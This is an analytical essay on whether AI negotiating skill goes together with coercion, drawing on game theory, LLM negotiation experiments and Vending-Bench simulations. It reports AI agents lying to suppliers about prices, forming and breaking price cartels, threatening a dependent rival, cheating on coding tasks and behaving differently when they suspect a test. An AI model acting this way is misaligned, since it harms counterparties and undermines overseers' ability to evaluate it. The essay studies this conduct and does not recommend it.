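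Another argument is that if an agent considers every available action and picks the one that brings it the largest share, it will make a threat whenever that is the best option, even if nobody taught it to. The shop's threat is worth making if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. An agent has to estimate that chance even to decide against making the threat. So a system that never threatens anyone, because it has calculated that threats aren't worth making, may still have all the skill needed to make them.

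An experiment with small neural networks gives this search argument some support. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in any single round by defecting. They first trained an agent against many simple players with fixed rules, and it learned to work out what kind of partner it had and adapt. They then trained a new agent only against that adaptable agent. The new agent, rewarded only for its own score, learned to push its partner into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorters trained against each other, the pressure they put on each other made both more cooperative.

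The agents were not rewarded for extortion itself, but it led them to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues instead told the agents who their partners were, or trained them only against one another, the agents ended up defecting. An earlier paper, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), found a similar sequence in agents designed to take account of how their partners learn. But "extortion" has a technical meaning in this game. The punishment is to defect, which always benefits the punisher in that round, so these agents never had to convince a partner that they would hurt themselves to hurt it. They are more like a shop that refuses to buy than a shop that threatens to wreck a van.

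Dafoe and colleagues had expected the two skills to be hard to train separately, for a more general reason. Competition between groups has been a major driver of cooperation in biological evolution and human history, and it is also a good training method because the opponents get harder to beat as the learner improves. A developer who uses it to teach agents to cooperate may also teach them to coerce and compete.

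Language models may not need such training. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) places blackmail on a continuum with ultimatums, unequal treaties and the take-it-or-leave-it contracts of monopolists, and argues that models learn all of these from the same human writing. A model that has read enough to haggle has probably also read enough to know how extortion works. But people also write a great deal about why blackmail is wrong, so the argument explains what a model knows better than it explains what the model will do.

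### The case for separate skills

Schelling objected to the phrase "bargaining skill" if it implies that the advantage goes to whoever is cleverer or better at debate. He imagined a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. The man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. Being a good listener can also be a handicap, because a party known to be unable to receive messages cannot be talked out of its commitment.

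AI systems might be at a particular disadvantage here because, as Clifton (2020) observes in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, they lack the signals that evolution gave people for showing that they mean what they say, such as visible anger. A supplier might believe a furious shopkeeper but not a calm program that can obviously calculate that doing the harm would cost the shop 1. But if the supplier could inspect the program and confirm that it will do the harm after any refusal, that would be better evidence than visible anger. Clifton therefore leaves open whether AI will make commitments easier or harder to believe.

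Schelling's argument shows that cleverness is different from success in bargaining, but it gives no reason to think that a good haggler would be a bad extorter. The obstinacy that gets the man his $10 would also help a buyer hold out for a house at $16,000. The same limit applies to the result in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, in which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized language model to haggle over prices until it got better terms than much larger models.

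Leverage is a better reason to separate the two. A negotiator can't threaten to wreck a van without some means of wrecking it, however well it talks. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, keeps these things apart in a model of bargaining between humans and AI. One number, p, stands for advantages such as patience, commitment and speed. The disagreement points separately record what each side would be left with, including any costs that the other could impose. For the two firms, if money can change hands freely, this gives a weighted version of the equal-gains rule:

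A's share = d(A) + p × [S − d(A) − d(B)].

With p at one half, this is the ordinary rule. Suppose a more skilled shop has a p of 0.7.

| | Shop has no way to harm the supplier | Shop can do the harm and has committed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shop (p = 0.5) | 5 / 5 | 7 / 3 |
| Skilled shop (p = 0.7) | 7 / 3 | 10.2 / −0.2 |

A skilled shop without leverage and an ordinary shop with it each get 7. Someone who sees only the terms an AI system obtains could easily mistake its owner's power for its own skill, or the reverse. The shop with both advantages takes more than the whole value of the deal, leaving the supplier slightly worse off than if the two firms had never met. Mohseni worries about this kind of outcome with AI, in which an agreement is peaceful and acceptable to both sides but still leaves the weaker one worse off than before.

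Kalai and Kalai give another reason to separate the skills. They split a game into a search for the largest total payoff and a contest over the difference between the players' payoffs. Someone has to know how many customers are at the airport to see that one hot-dog vendor should move there, but a vendor has to know how much each can hurt the other's business to win the contest. A system could be excellent at the search and have no experience of the contest.

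A neutral mediator is in this position. It looks for terms that suit both sides and has no share of its own to enlarge, so it needs understanding and communication but has little use for threats. It would still learn where each side is weakest, because people often tell a mediator what they would settle for, and it could be a formidable opponent if it stopped being neutral.

Dafoe and colleagues themselves suggest that some abilities may favour cooperation over coercion:

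- Cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing and bind nobody. The other side can ignore them if listening does it no good.
- Multilateral commitments, such as contracts, which need the consent of everyone they bind. A shop can commit itself to a threat without asking anybody.
- Trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies what an agent has observed, all of which may help honest agents more than deceptive ones.

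They offer these as conjectures, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise recommends developing such skills faster than the more dangerous ones. The conjectures are reasonable, but a determined coercer could get round each of these abilities. Ignoring a threat doesn't protect anyone if the shop has already committed itself to the harm. People also sign contracts under duress, and a reputation system can spread the news that the shop always carries out its threats, which makes its next threat easier to believe. So these abilities seem to favour cooperation without separating the two skills.

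Even if an agent has to specialise in either building trust or lying, a talent for building trust might serve it very well in coercion. A coercer needs people to believe it, and a threat backed by a real commitment is an honest statement. In a blog post called *Cooperative AI*, a member of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff wrote that cooperation requires the same abilities as deception, manipulation and extortion. A reader replied that the AI best suited to building trust probably cannot also be the best liar, just as a role-playing character has limited points to spend on its talents. That may be true of lying, which Smith and colleagues also treat as a distinct ability, since a deceiver must find out what its target cannot check and then keep a false story consistent.

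### How far the arguments reach

The claim that skill at settlement logically entails skill at coercion is the easiest to reject. A simple program could ask both firms for their figures and propose the equal-gains split every time. If the firms reported honestly, they would often reach good settlements, even though the program couldn't threaten anyone. One could rescue the claim by defining bargaining skill as getting the largest share by any means, including coercion, but Schelling pointed out that such definitions tell us only that "negotiations are won by those who win."

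The search argument comes closest to showing that an agent that settles well must also coerce well, but it assumes that the agent has a harmful action available, cares only about its own share, and searches well enough to find threats that would increase that share. A system can be good at settling without meeting any of these conditions. For example, an agent that gives some weight to the supplier's interests might know that a threat would increase its share and still not make it.

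The argument from Dafoe and colleagues that settlement and coercion draw on shared abilities is strong for the half of bargaining that concerns how to divide a total. Whether the shop holds out for 7 by refusing to deal or by threatening harm, it must judge what the supplier will accept and convince the supplier that it will act even at its own expense. The threat also requires a means of doing harm and some assurance that the harm will not follow if the supplier complies, but a capable negotiator could probably master these additions quickly. The argument is weaker for the search for a larger total, which requires an understanding of the other side but not much firmness. The important distinction may therefore be Schelling's, between the distributional and efficiency sides of bargaining. An AI system that gets good settlements mainly by enlarging the deal has less of the ability needed for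 coercion than one that gets them by holding out.

Whether skill at settling and skill at coercing go together in trained systems depends on how developers train them, so abstract argument can't answer the question. A system trained among rivals who can hurt one another gets plenty of practice in using harm, while one trained only to haggle over prices, with no way of hurting the other side, gets none. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, both its bargaining power and the harm that people would suffer if bargaining failed will grow, but says that neither is a result of the model. General ability also complicates the evidence, because if larger models are better at everything, they will be better at both settling and coercing even if the two skills have nothing special in common.

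### Five predictions

The two positions lead to different predictions about how AI systems and the people they deal with will behave, and several of these can be tested.

| Prediction | If one skill serves both | If the skills are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Better bargainers threaten more | Yes, if they have a way to do harm and are willing to use it | No link among systems of similar general ability |
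| Training for bargaining profit produces threats | Yes, once the training includes harmful actions that pay | Only if the training also teaches coercion in its own right |
| Removing threats costs profit | Yes, even in deals where no threat was possible | Only the income from the threats themselves |
| Threats work on people | More often when a better bargainer makes them | Success depends on leverage and obstinacy, and little on skill |
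| Targets can learn to resist | Learning to bargain well goes most of the way | They need separate training in resisting |

Under the weighted rule, how much a skilled bargainer gains by threatening depends on whether its skill carries over to threats. If the skilled shop's p stays at 0.7 when it threatens, the threat raises its share from 7 to 10.2, a gain of 3.2 compared with the ordinary shop's 2. If its p falls to 0.5 when it threatens, it gets 7 whether or not it threatens. Better bargainers would then have less reason to threaten than worse ones. An experiment would have to separate skill at threatening from willingness to threaten, since a model that refuses to threaten anyone will behave the same whether or not its skill carries over.

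To test for coercion, experiments on training for profit need to give agents a way to harm each other, and much of the recent work on haggling has not. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that training a model for bargaining profit made it less honest, even though deception was not rewarded, which suggests that training for profit can bring unwanted tactics. But the buyers and sellers in that experiment could do nothing worse than mislead each other or fail to agree. The model trained by Liu and colleagues learned to open with very low offers and then insist that it could go no higher, which is a commitment to refuse. Agents in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) did learn to exploit their partners in several simple games, which is nearer to what a test would need.

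A shop that gives up threats will lose money if its threats were working, whether or not settlement and coercion use the same skill, so the loss alone doesn't show that they do. To show a shared skill, we would need to see the shop also do worse in negotiations where it never had a way to do harm. If its results there stayed the same, a developer could train a system not to threaten and lose only the profits of extortion, which few honest users would want.

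Whether threats work on people matters most to the search argument. An agent that looks only for profit won't make threats if people usually refuse out of anger or call the police. But it might discover that threatening only a risk of harm works well enough, since such threats can be profitable even if they succeed less often. Clifton warns that research on credible commitment, which many people want because it could support peaceful agreements, could also make threats more effective and more common.

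The harm done by a skill that serves both settlement and coercion may depend on how well the other party can resist. Dafoe and colleagues hope that gains in cooperative skill will add up while gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, as two chess players who both train hard remain about as evenly matched as before. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) gives a reason to expect some cancelling in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Certain extortion strategies defeat any partner that merely learns to make the best of its situation, because giving in remains its best reply. But a partner that realised the extorter could change too might punish the extortion until it stopped. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent needs to be able to resist exploitation while avoiding an escalating conflict. Designers might also build in defences such as those in *Implementing surrogate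 goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). Gains in coercive skill cancel out only between parties that improve together, so a small supplier with no AI system of its own would face a better coercer and be no better at resisting.

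## What AI agents do when they bargain

If one skill serves both settlement and coercion, AI agents that get good terms by ordinary haggling should also do well with threats. Researchers can check this by having the same agents negotiate over the same thing repeatedly and changing only their instructions, as Smith and colleagues did with the time of a meeting.

### Choosing a time for a meeting

Two AI assistants had to agree on a meeting time for their users. One of them, the influencing agent, scored 1 for the slot its user preferred, 0.5 for an acceptable slot, and 0 for one that was bad for its user or for no meeting. Six language models took this role and three took the other, with about 100 negotiations planned for each pairing under each instruction.

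When Smith and colleagues told the influencing agent to negotiate fairly, it won its preferred slot in only 2.7 per cent of runs. They then told it to persuade, deceive or coerce.

| Instruction | Preferred slot | No meeting | Any other slot | Wins as a share of wins and breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 28.8% | 51% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 84% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 1.8% | 54% |

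The fair negotiators did better than the 2.7 per cent figure alone would indicate. Deception raised the average score by 0.29, which is possible only if at least about three-quarters of the fair negotiations ended at an acceptable slot. An agent that insists on its preferred slot therefore gives up a fairly safe half point for a chance of a whole one, which raises its average score only if it succeeds more than half the time.

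Persuasion and coercion barely pass that test. Agents told to coerce won outright much more often than agents told to persuade, but when they didn't win, almost every run ended without a meeting, which is worse for both users than a compromise. Deception passes easily, perhaps because an agent that believes a false story has no reason to resist.

Most of the breakdowns under coercion happened when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Under persuasion, too, Sonnet tended to offer a compromise slot, which the influencing agent turned down. Across the 18 pairings, the instruction to coerce raised the influencing agent's score in nine and lowered it in seven, while deception raised it in 15 and lowered it in none. An agent's success at coercion in this experiment therefore depended on both models in the pair and shouldn't be read as the skill of one of them.

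Negotiations under the coercion instructions were also limited to eight messages, while the others could last for 12. Some of the 44.7 per cent that ended without a deal might have reached one with four more messages, so that figure is the highest the failure rate would have been under the longer limit. Nobody knows whether the extra deals would have been outright wins or compromises.

### Ability and willingness

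The models differed widely in how often they made threats. In the study's other tests of coercion, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 threatened the other agent in nearly every run. Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs across the whole study and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. All 21 threats came in the scheduling negotiation, and all were to give the other agent a bad review or report.

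This changes how to read the 53.5 per cent. The two Claude models played the influencing agent in about a third of the scheduling runs, so about a third of the "coercion" runs contain almost no threats. Only 1.8 per cent of all runs ended between an outright win and no meeting, so the Claude runs must usually have ended at one extreme or the other too. In some of those runs the agent may have refused to take part, which left the meeting unscheduled. In the rest, it seems to have stubbornly turned down every other slot without threatening anything. Such hard bargaining probably accounts for some of the wins that the study records under coercion.

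In the study's oversight tests, one agent needed another's approval. Coercion worked less well than persuasion or deception. The models that made the most threats won approval no more often than one that made almost none.

Smith and colleagues try to separate ability from willingness by giving two estimates. The first compares every run in which they gave the instruction with the baseline, so a refusal counts as a failure. It estimates what would happen if someone gave a company's agent that instruction. The second includes only the runs in which the agent tried to coerce, so it is closer to a measure of ability. But a model that coerces only some of the time may do so mainly when coercion looks most promising. A check that avoids this selection gave a lower figure for coercion, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the second estimate probably overstates what attempts at coercion achieve.

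With only four threats in 2,240 runs, neither estimate is strong evidence of what Sonnet 4.6 could do if it were willing to make threats. Testing that would require training away its unwillingness first, and few developers would want to publish the result.

### Training a model to haggle for profit

A more direct test is to make a model better at bargaining and see what else changes. Liu and colleagues, whose mid-sized model learned to get better prices than much larger ones, rewarded their buyer only for its share of the available gain:

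reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost).

One of the products was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer could spend up to $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so there was $32.76 to divide. Neither side knew the other's limit. At a price of $30, the buyer would get $26 of the $32.76, for a reward of about 0.79. The reward was 0 if the talks failed, and the buyer lost a full point for offering more than the budget.

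Over about 30,000 practice negotiations, the buyer went through four phases. It first learned to open with lower and lower offers. Soon the offers were so low that sellers walked away, and the share of completed deals fell to its lowest point. The buyer then conceded a little more, and the share recovered. In the last and longest phase, it returned to very low opening offers but kept the sellers talking and closed about 90 per cent of the deals that were possible.

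Before training, the model opened at $50 for the cologne and went up to its limit of $56 on its second turn, so it gained nothing. The trained model opened at $10, rose to $25 and then $30, and told the seller it could go no higher, though its limit was still $56. Unlike the seller in Schelling's house example, this seller did not know the buyer's limit, and it accepted the bluff even though the buyer had made no bet to back it up.

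Liu and colleagues then gave the seller different personalities. One version begged, one insulted and threatened the buyer, and one refused nearly everything. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, bargained with the same sellers.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model before training | GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
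| Insulting and threatening | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

The threatening seller cut the trained buyer's score by about a third and GPT-5.4's by more than two-thirds. So training for profit also made the model harder to intimidate, even though the sellers it trained against had not been told to bully it. This is some evidence that bargaining and coercion share a skill, at least when it comes to resisting threats.

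But a seller in this experiment could do nothing worse than refuse to sell, and an empty threat is easier to ignore than one the seller can carry out. The seller that refused to give way also did more damage to all three buyers than the one that threatened. This fits Schelling's view that a bargainer gains more from being unable to give way than from sounding fierce.

The scores may somewhat overstate the trained buyer's performance. Failed talks count as 0, so when many talks fail, its average score should be well below its average share in completed deals. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, it completed only 75 per cent of the possible deals, yet Liu and colleagues report 0.408 for both figures. If 0.408 is the average share in completed deals, the average score would be at most about 0.31, still well above the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 got as a buyer against the same seller.

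The experiment doesn't show whether the buyer would have learned to make threats of its own. The buyer could only make an offer, accept one, reject one or leave, and none of these harms the seller beyond the lost sale.

### A year of running a vending machine

The company Andon Labs has built a test that, in one version, lets agents hurt each other. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

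Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. Andon finds that the most successful models keep working at the same rate all year and find good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by changing suppliers. The final balance therefore partly measures bargaining skill, along with planning and record-keeping.

In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and co-operate, but each is scored on its own balance. Unlike Liu and colleagues' buyers, these agents have rivals whom they can undercut, supply or cut off.

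The clearest example of coercion came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026. It made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then threatened to cut them off. The shop also made its supplier dependent on it, by buying up the supplier's only other customer, but it didn't follow up with a threat. Wertheimer might call Mythos Preview's threat hard bargaining if the model was free to stop selling. Creating the dependence is power-seeking in the narrow sense, whether or not the threat was coercive.

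Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the conduct of Mythos Preview, and of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, as deceptive and power-seeking. Yet Opus 4.6 almost never threatened anyone when Smith and colleagues told it to. A direct order to coerce somebody is easy to recognise and refuse, but an agent given the innocent-looking order to make as much money as possible may end up doing things it would have refused to do if asked directly.

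Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon tested in May, behaved much better. Andon found no deceptive or power-seeking conduct. The model still joined some price cartels, though fewer than its predecessors had, and it earned less than they did.

An agent could earn less on Vending-Bench because it is more gullible, rather than because it behaves well, since many of the suppliers there try to exploit it. Anthropic found in its own assessment that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for example against instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads.

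The improvement did not last in the next model, Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes as a step back towards the earlier models. Andon thinks that models misbehave where their training has rewarded it, but make excuses to avoid seeing themselves as bad. This is a guess about motives based on what the models write, and other explanations would fit the same text.

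### Eleven broken truces

In July, Andon put Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Vending Times (2026), the three began to co-ordinate prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, by Andon's count, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one.

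Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 but didn't tell Kimi for a week, during which both rivals undercut it, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed similar arrangements, such as setting minimum prices or dividing up the products.

Opus 5 broke promises when it broke truces, but that isn't coercion in any sense that philosophers or judges use. Where it had promised to keep prices high, customers gained when it broke the promise. If anything, a record of eleven broken truces should make an agent worse at coercion, because its rivals have good reason to doubt that it will leave them alone if they give in.

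Opus 5 came closer to using leverage when it set itself up as a wholesaler without being told to. It offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A rival that declined would have been no worse off than before, so on most accounts this was an offer rather than a threat. If the rivals had come to rely on the cheap stock, Opus 5 would have been in the same position as Mythos Preview was when it made its threat.

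### Three models that lied and did not collude

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three newer models. Each ran its own vending machine for six separate years, and the three then competed in four Arena games. None colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, while Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

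All three deceived their suppliers. Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Even by this strict test, Opus 5.5 lied about what it paid. It was buying sodas at $1.35, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. On another occasion, Opus 5.5 took its real prices, reduced them all by about a fifth, and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged.

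These lies are false claims about an outside option. Under the outside option principle, a buyer who convincingly invents a good offer gets the same price as one who really has it. The supplier faces no threat and isn't worse off than if it had lost the sale, but it has conceded 35 cents a can because of a competing offer that doesn't exist.

GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. It was the first OpenAI model that Andon had caught lying to suppliers. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals, and it wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Like Opus 5.5, it turned down most customers who wanted refunds. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest balance of any model at that point, had never lied.

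### Earnings compared with conduct

The balances in this table are averages over five or six years of running a machine alone. The conduct towards rivals comes from the Arena.

| Model | Average balance | Deception | Collusion | Threats and leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None | None reported | None reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers | None | None reported |
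| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes | Cartels in all six games | Tied discounts to rivals' retail prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes | Power-seeking |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals | None | None reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers | Rejected about 30 times | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside September's top ten | None found | Some cartels | None found |
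| Claude Mythos Preview | Outside September's top ten | Yes | None reported | Threatened a dependent rival's supply |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model in the table and had the cleanest record, with no deception, cartels or threats. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned 93 per cent as much. Astra's result refutes the strong claim that a successful bargainer must also behave coercively, but it doesn't show that Astra would be bad at coercion if it tried.

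The weaker claim of a shared skill is harder to judge. A model that runs a machine alone has no rivals, so none of its balance in the table can come from fixing prices or threatening competitors. If the models with high balances were also the ones that coerced rivals in the Arena, profits from coercion could not explain the overlap. We would have to look for a shared ability or something similar in their training.

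Results within the Claude family hint at a link between misconduct and earnings. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less. Opus 5.5 did not form cartels as Opus 5 had, and it also earned less. But Opus 4.8 was also easier to exploit, which could explain its lower earnings. The gap of about $1,950 between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may be chance, since Andon gives a margin of ±$2,094 on the Opus 5 figure alone. The OpenAI models do not fit the pattern, since Astra earned more than Sol with less misconduct.

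Deception can raise profit even when there are no rivals, because the agent still deals with suppliers. A lie that lowers the price of every can by 35 cents adds that saving to the agent's balance. The table may therefore reflect some profit from lying, but measuring how much would require stopping the same model from lying while changing nothing else.

### What small simulations can show

One run is enough to show that a model can do something, and Mythos Preview showed that AI agents can work out for themselves that they are able to threaten a rival who depends on them. Five or six runs are too few to tell reliably how often they do it. A model that colluded in half of its games would still have about a one in sixteen chance of not colluding in any of four games. Andon found that three models did not collude, and for Opus 5.5 the thirty recorded refusals make this finding more convincing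 than four games without collusion would alone.

Smith and colleagues ran far more negotiations, with over 52,000 usable ones across four of their five tests. But with about 100 runs per pairing and instruction, they can reliably detect only effects of roughly 13 to 25 percentage points in a single pairing. They can conclude with some confidence that deception beats coercion across all the models, but not with much confidence that one model is a slightly better coercer than another. Checking whether the best bargainers are also the best coercers would require ranking the models.

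How a model behaves also depends on the setting. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models and a better overall conduct score than Opus 4.8. Five days later, as TechFeed notes, Andon published its account of the fake quotes and broken agreements. In Andon's tests, Opus 4.8 behaved well and Opus 5 did not. Anthropic had used its standard audits, while Andon had given the models a year, a profit target and competitors. Both results can be right, and if they are, a claim about how coercive a model is means little unless it specifies the setting.

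Making threats is less risky in a simulation than in real life. A real wholesaler who threatens to cut off a customer may face a lawsuit, lose other customers who hear about it, or find that the customer has quietly signed with someone else. An agent trained to maximise profit might behave better if it faced those risks, or it might become more careful about where it leaves evidence.

### Agents that suspect a test

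In November, Andon reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had spent much of its simulated year wondering whether it was being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of Andon's post, reports that the model remembered the research paper about the benchmark and how the benchmark set customer demand. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and thought a customer's complaint was a test question.

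The model was partly right, since Andon's public description mentions bankrupt suppliers and costly refunds. But it ran the business timidly. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and paid about 40 per cent more than it needed to for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra to lead with $16,484. Andon attributes only part of the poor result to caution, and the model also had trouble remembering things.

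A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its conduct as well as its earnings. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a coding task that offered the model a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when one added sentence told it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made hardly any difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task, which had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. These results come from a couple of days' work, so peralice calls them tentative. None of the tasks involved negotiation.

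Developers know that models may behave differently when they think they are being tested, but have said little about how much. Anthropic's reviewers looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits and judged that in 43 per cent of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

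Smith and colleagues point out that a model that suspects a scenario isn't real might behave more safely because it thinks someone is watching, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Their experiments did not control for this suspicion. People who play a ruthless trader in a video game usually know the difference between the game and their job, but Andon's co-founder has argued that nobody has established whether AI models can reliably do the same.

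A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the comparison of earnings with conduct. If the suspicion made the model cautious in every way, it would haggle weakly with suppliers and also avoid threatening its rivals, so its earnings and its misconduct would fall together. Comparing it with a model that suspected nothing would then make bargaining and coercion look like a single skill, when only the suspicion linked them. Andon could easily check for this by adding peralice's sentence to half of its Arena games and seeing whether the haggling and the threats change by the same amount.

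## How often threats succeed

How much an AI agent could gain by coercing people depends on how often they give in. In the running example, the shop's threat has to succeed more than 75 per cent of the time to be worth making, and even a threat of a 25 per cent risk of harm has to succeed 43 per cent of the time. Those thresholds come from invented payoffs. The best evidence on real success rates comes from laboratory games and the history of threats between states, and little of it involves AI.

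### Two trucks on a one-lane road

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published an experiment in which pairs of people ran imaginary trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. Each trip earned 60 cents, minus a cent for every second it took. The trucks travelled in opposite directions, and their short route had a stretch wide enough for only one truck. A company could also take a long, winding route, but it lost 10 cents on every such trip, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. A pair did best by taking turns on the short route.

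Some pairs could not block each other. In other pairs, either Acme alone or both companies had a gate that could close the short road to the other's truck. The table gives average earnings over 20 trips.

| Who had a gate | Acme | Bolt | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1.22 | $0.81 | $2.03 |
| Acme only | −$1.19 | −$2.87 | −$4.06 |
| Both | −$4.07 | −$4.69 | −$8.75 |

Acme made money when neither player had a gate and lost money when it had the only one, so being able to block Bolt left it worse off. Bolt lost even more when it had a gate too. *The Face of Bargaining* reports that agreement was most likely with no gates, less likely with one and least likely with two, and that only the pairs without gates maximised their earnings. According to *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), Deutsch and Krauss let players talk over headphones in a follow-up experiment, but this made no significant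 difference to what they earned.

Later critics doubted that the game tested threats. Closing a gate already harms the other player, and in the original experiment a player had no way to say "let me through, or I will close it." In a later game that resembled the prisoner's dilemma, threats were only messages, and pairs who could send them earned more than pairs who could send only promises or no messages.

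The money in the 1960 experiment was also imaginary. When the psychologist Philip Gallo ran a version for real money in 1966, pairs co-operated much better than those playing for imaginary money. Someone who can't actually lose $8.75 may care more about winning the standoff at the gate. The trucking game is therefore weak evidence about how threats work in general, though it shows that having a weapon can leave its owner worse off.

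### Threats without anger

*Hot or cold* (Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2011) tested threats that consisted only of words. In three experiments, people negotiated by computer with a simulated negotiator that sent either angry or threatening messages.

In the first experiment, anger won concessions because people took it as a sign of a threat. In the second, an open threat won larger concessions than anger did, partly because people thought the threatener had poise, meaning confidence and control over their own feelings and decisions. The third experiment found the same advantage for threats among people who had an attractive alternative to a deal.

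Clifton points out that AI systems lack the visible anger that helps people show they mean what they say. If calm threats work better than angry ones, this may matter little, and a program could even have an advantage because it can easily sound composed.

But these experiments measured how much people conceded, not whether making threats benefited the negotiator overall. A simulated negotiator loses nothing when a threat fails and has no reputation to damage. Most research on anger in negotiation has the same gap, because it uses scripted opponents and records only how the target reacts.

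### People who refuse to be extorted

The repeated prisoner's dilemma lets people punish someone who pushes them too far. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched students with computer programs that were either extortionate or generous. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives the details. The students played 60 rounds and didn't know that their opponent was a program. In each round, each player got €0.30 if both co-operated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got €0.50 and the other got nothing.

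The most extortionate program never co-operated in the round after the student defected. If the student co-operated, the program co-operated in the next round 69 per cent of the time when it had also just co-operated, and 54 per cent of the time when it had just defected. Against a student who always co-operated, it would therefore co-operate in about 64 per cent of rounds in the long run.

| Student's policy | Student's average per round | Program's average per round |
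|---|---|---|
| Always co-operate | 19 cents | 37 cents |
| Always defect | 10 cents | 10 cents |

A student who cares only about money should give in, since that nearly doubles the student's earnings. The extortionate programs beat every student they played but earned less than the generous programs. Many students did not co-operate fully, which cost them money and cost the program more. At the extremes in the table, refusing costs the student 9 cents a round and the program 27.

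People may be less willing to pay for this kind of punishment when they know they are facing a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) told people that their opponent was a computer and had them play for much longer, and extortion earned more than generosity. The longer game gave people more time to learn that co-operating earned them more, so knowing that they faced a computer may not fully explain the result. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people would resist an AI system as stubbornly as they resist each other.

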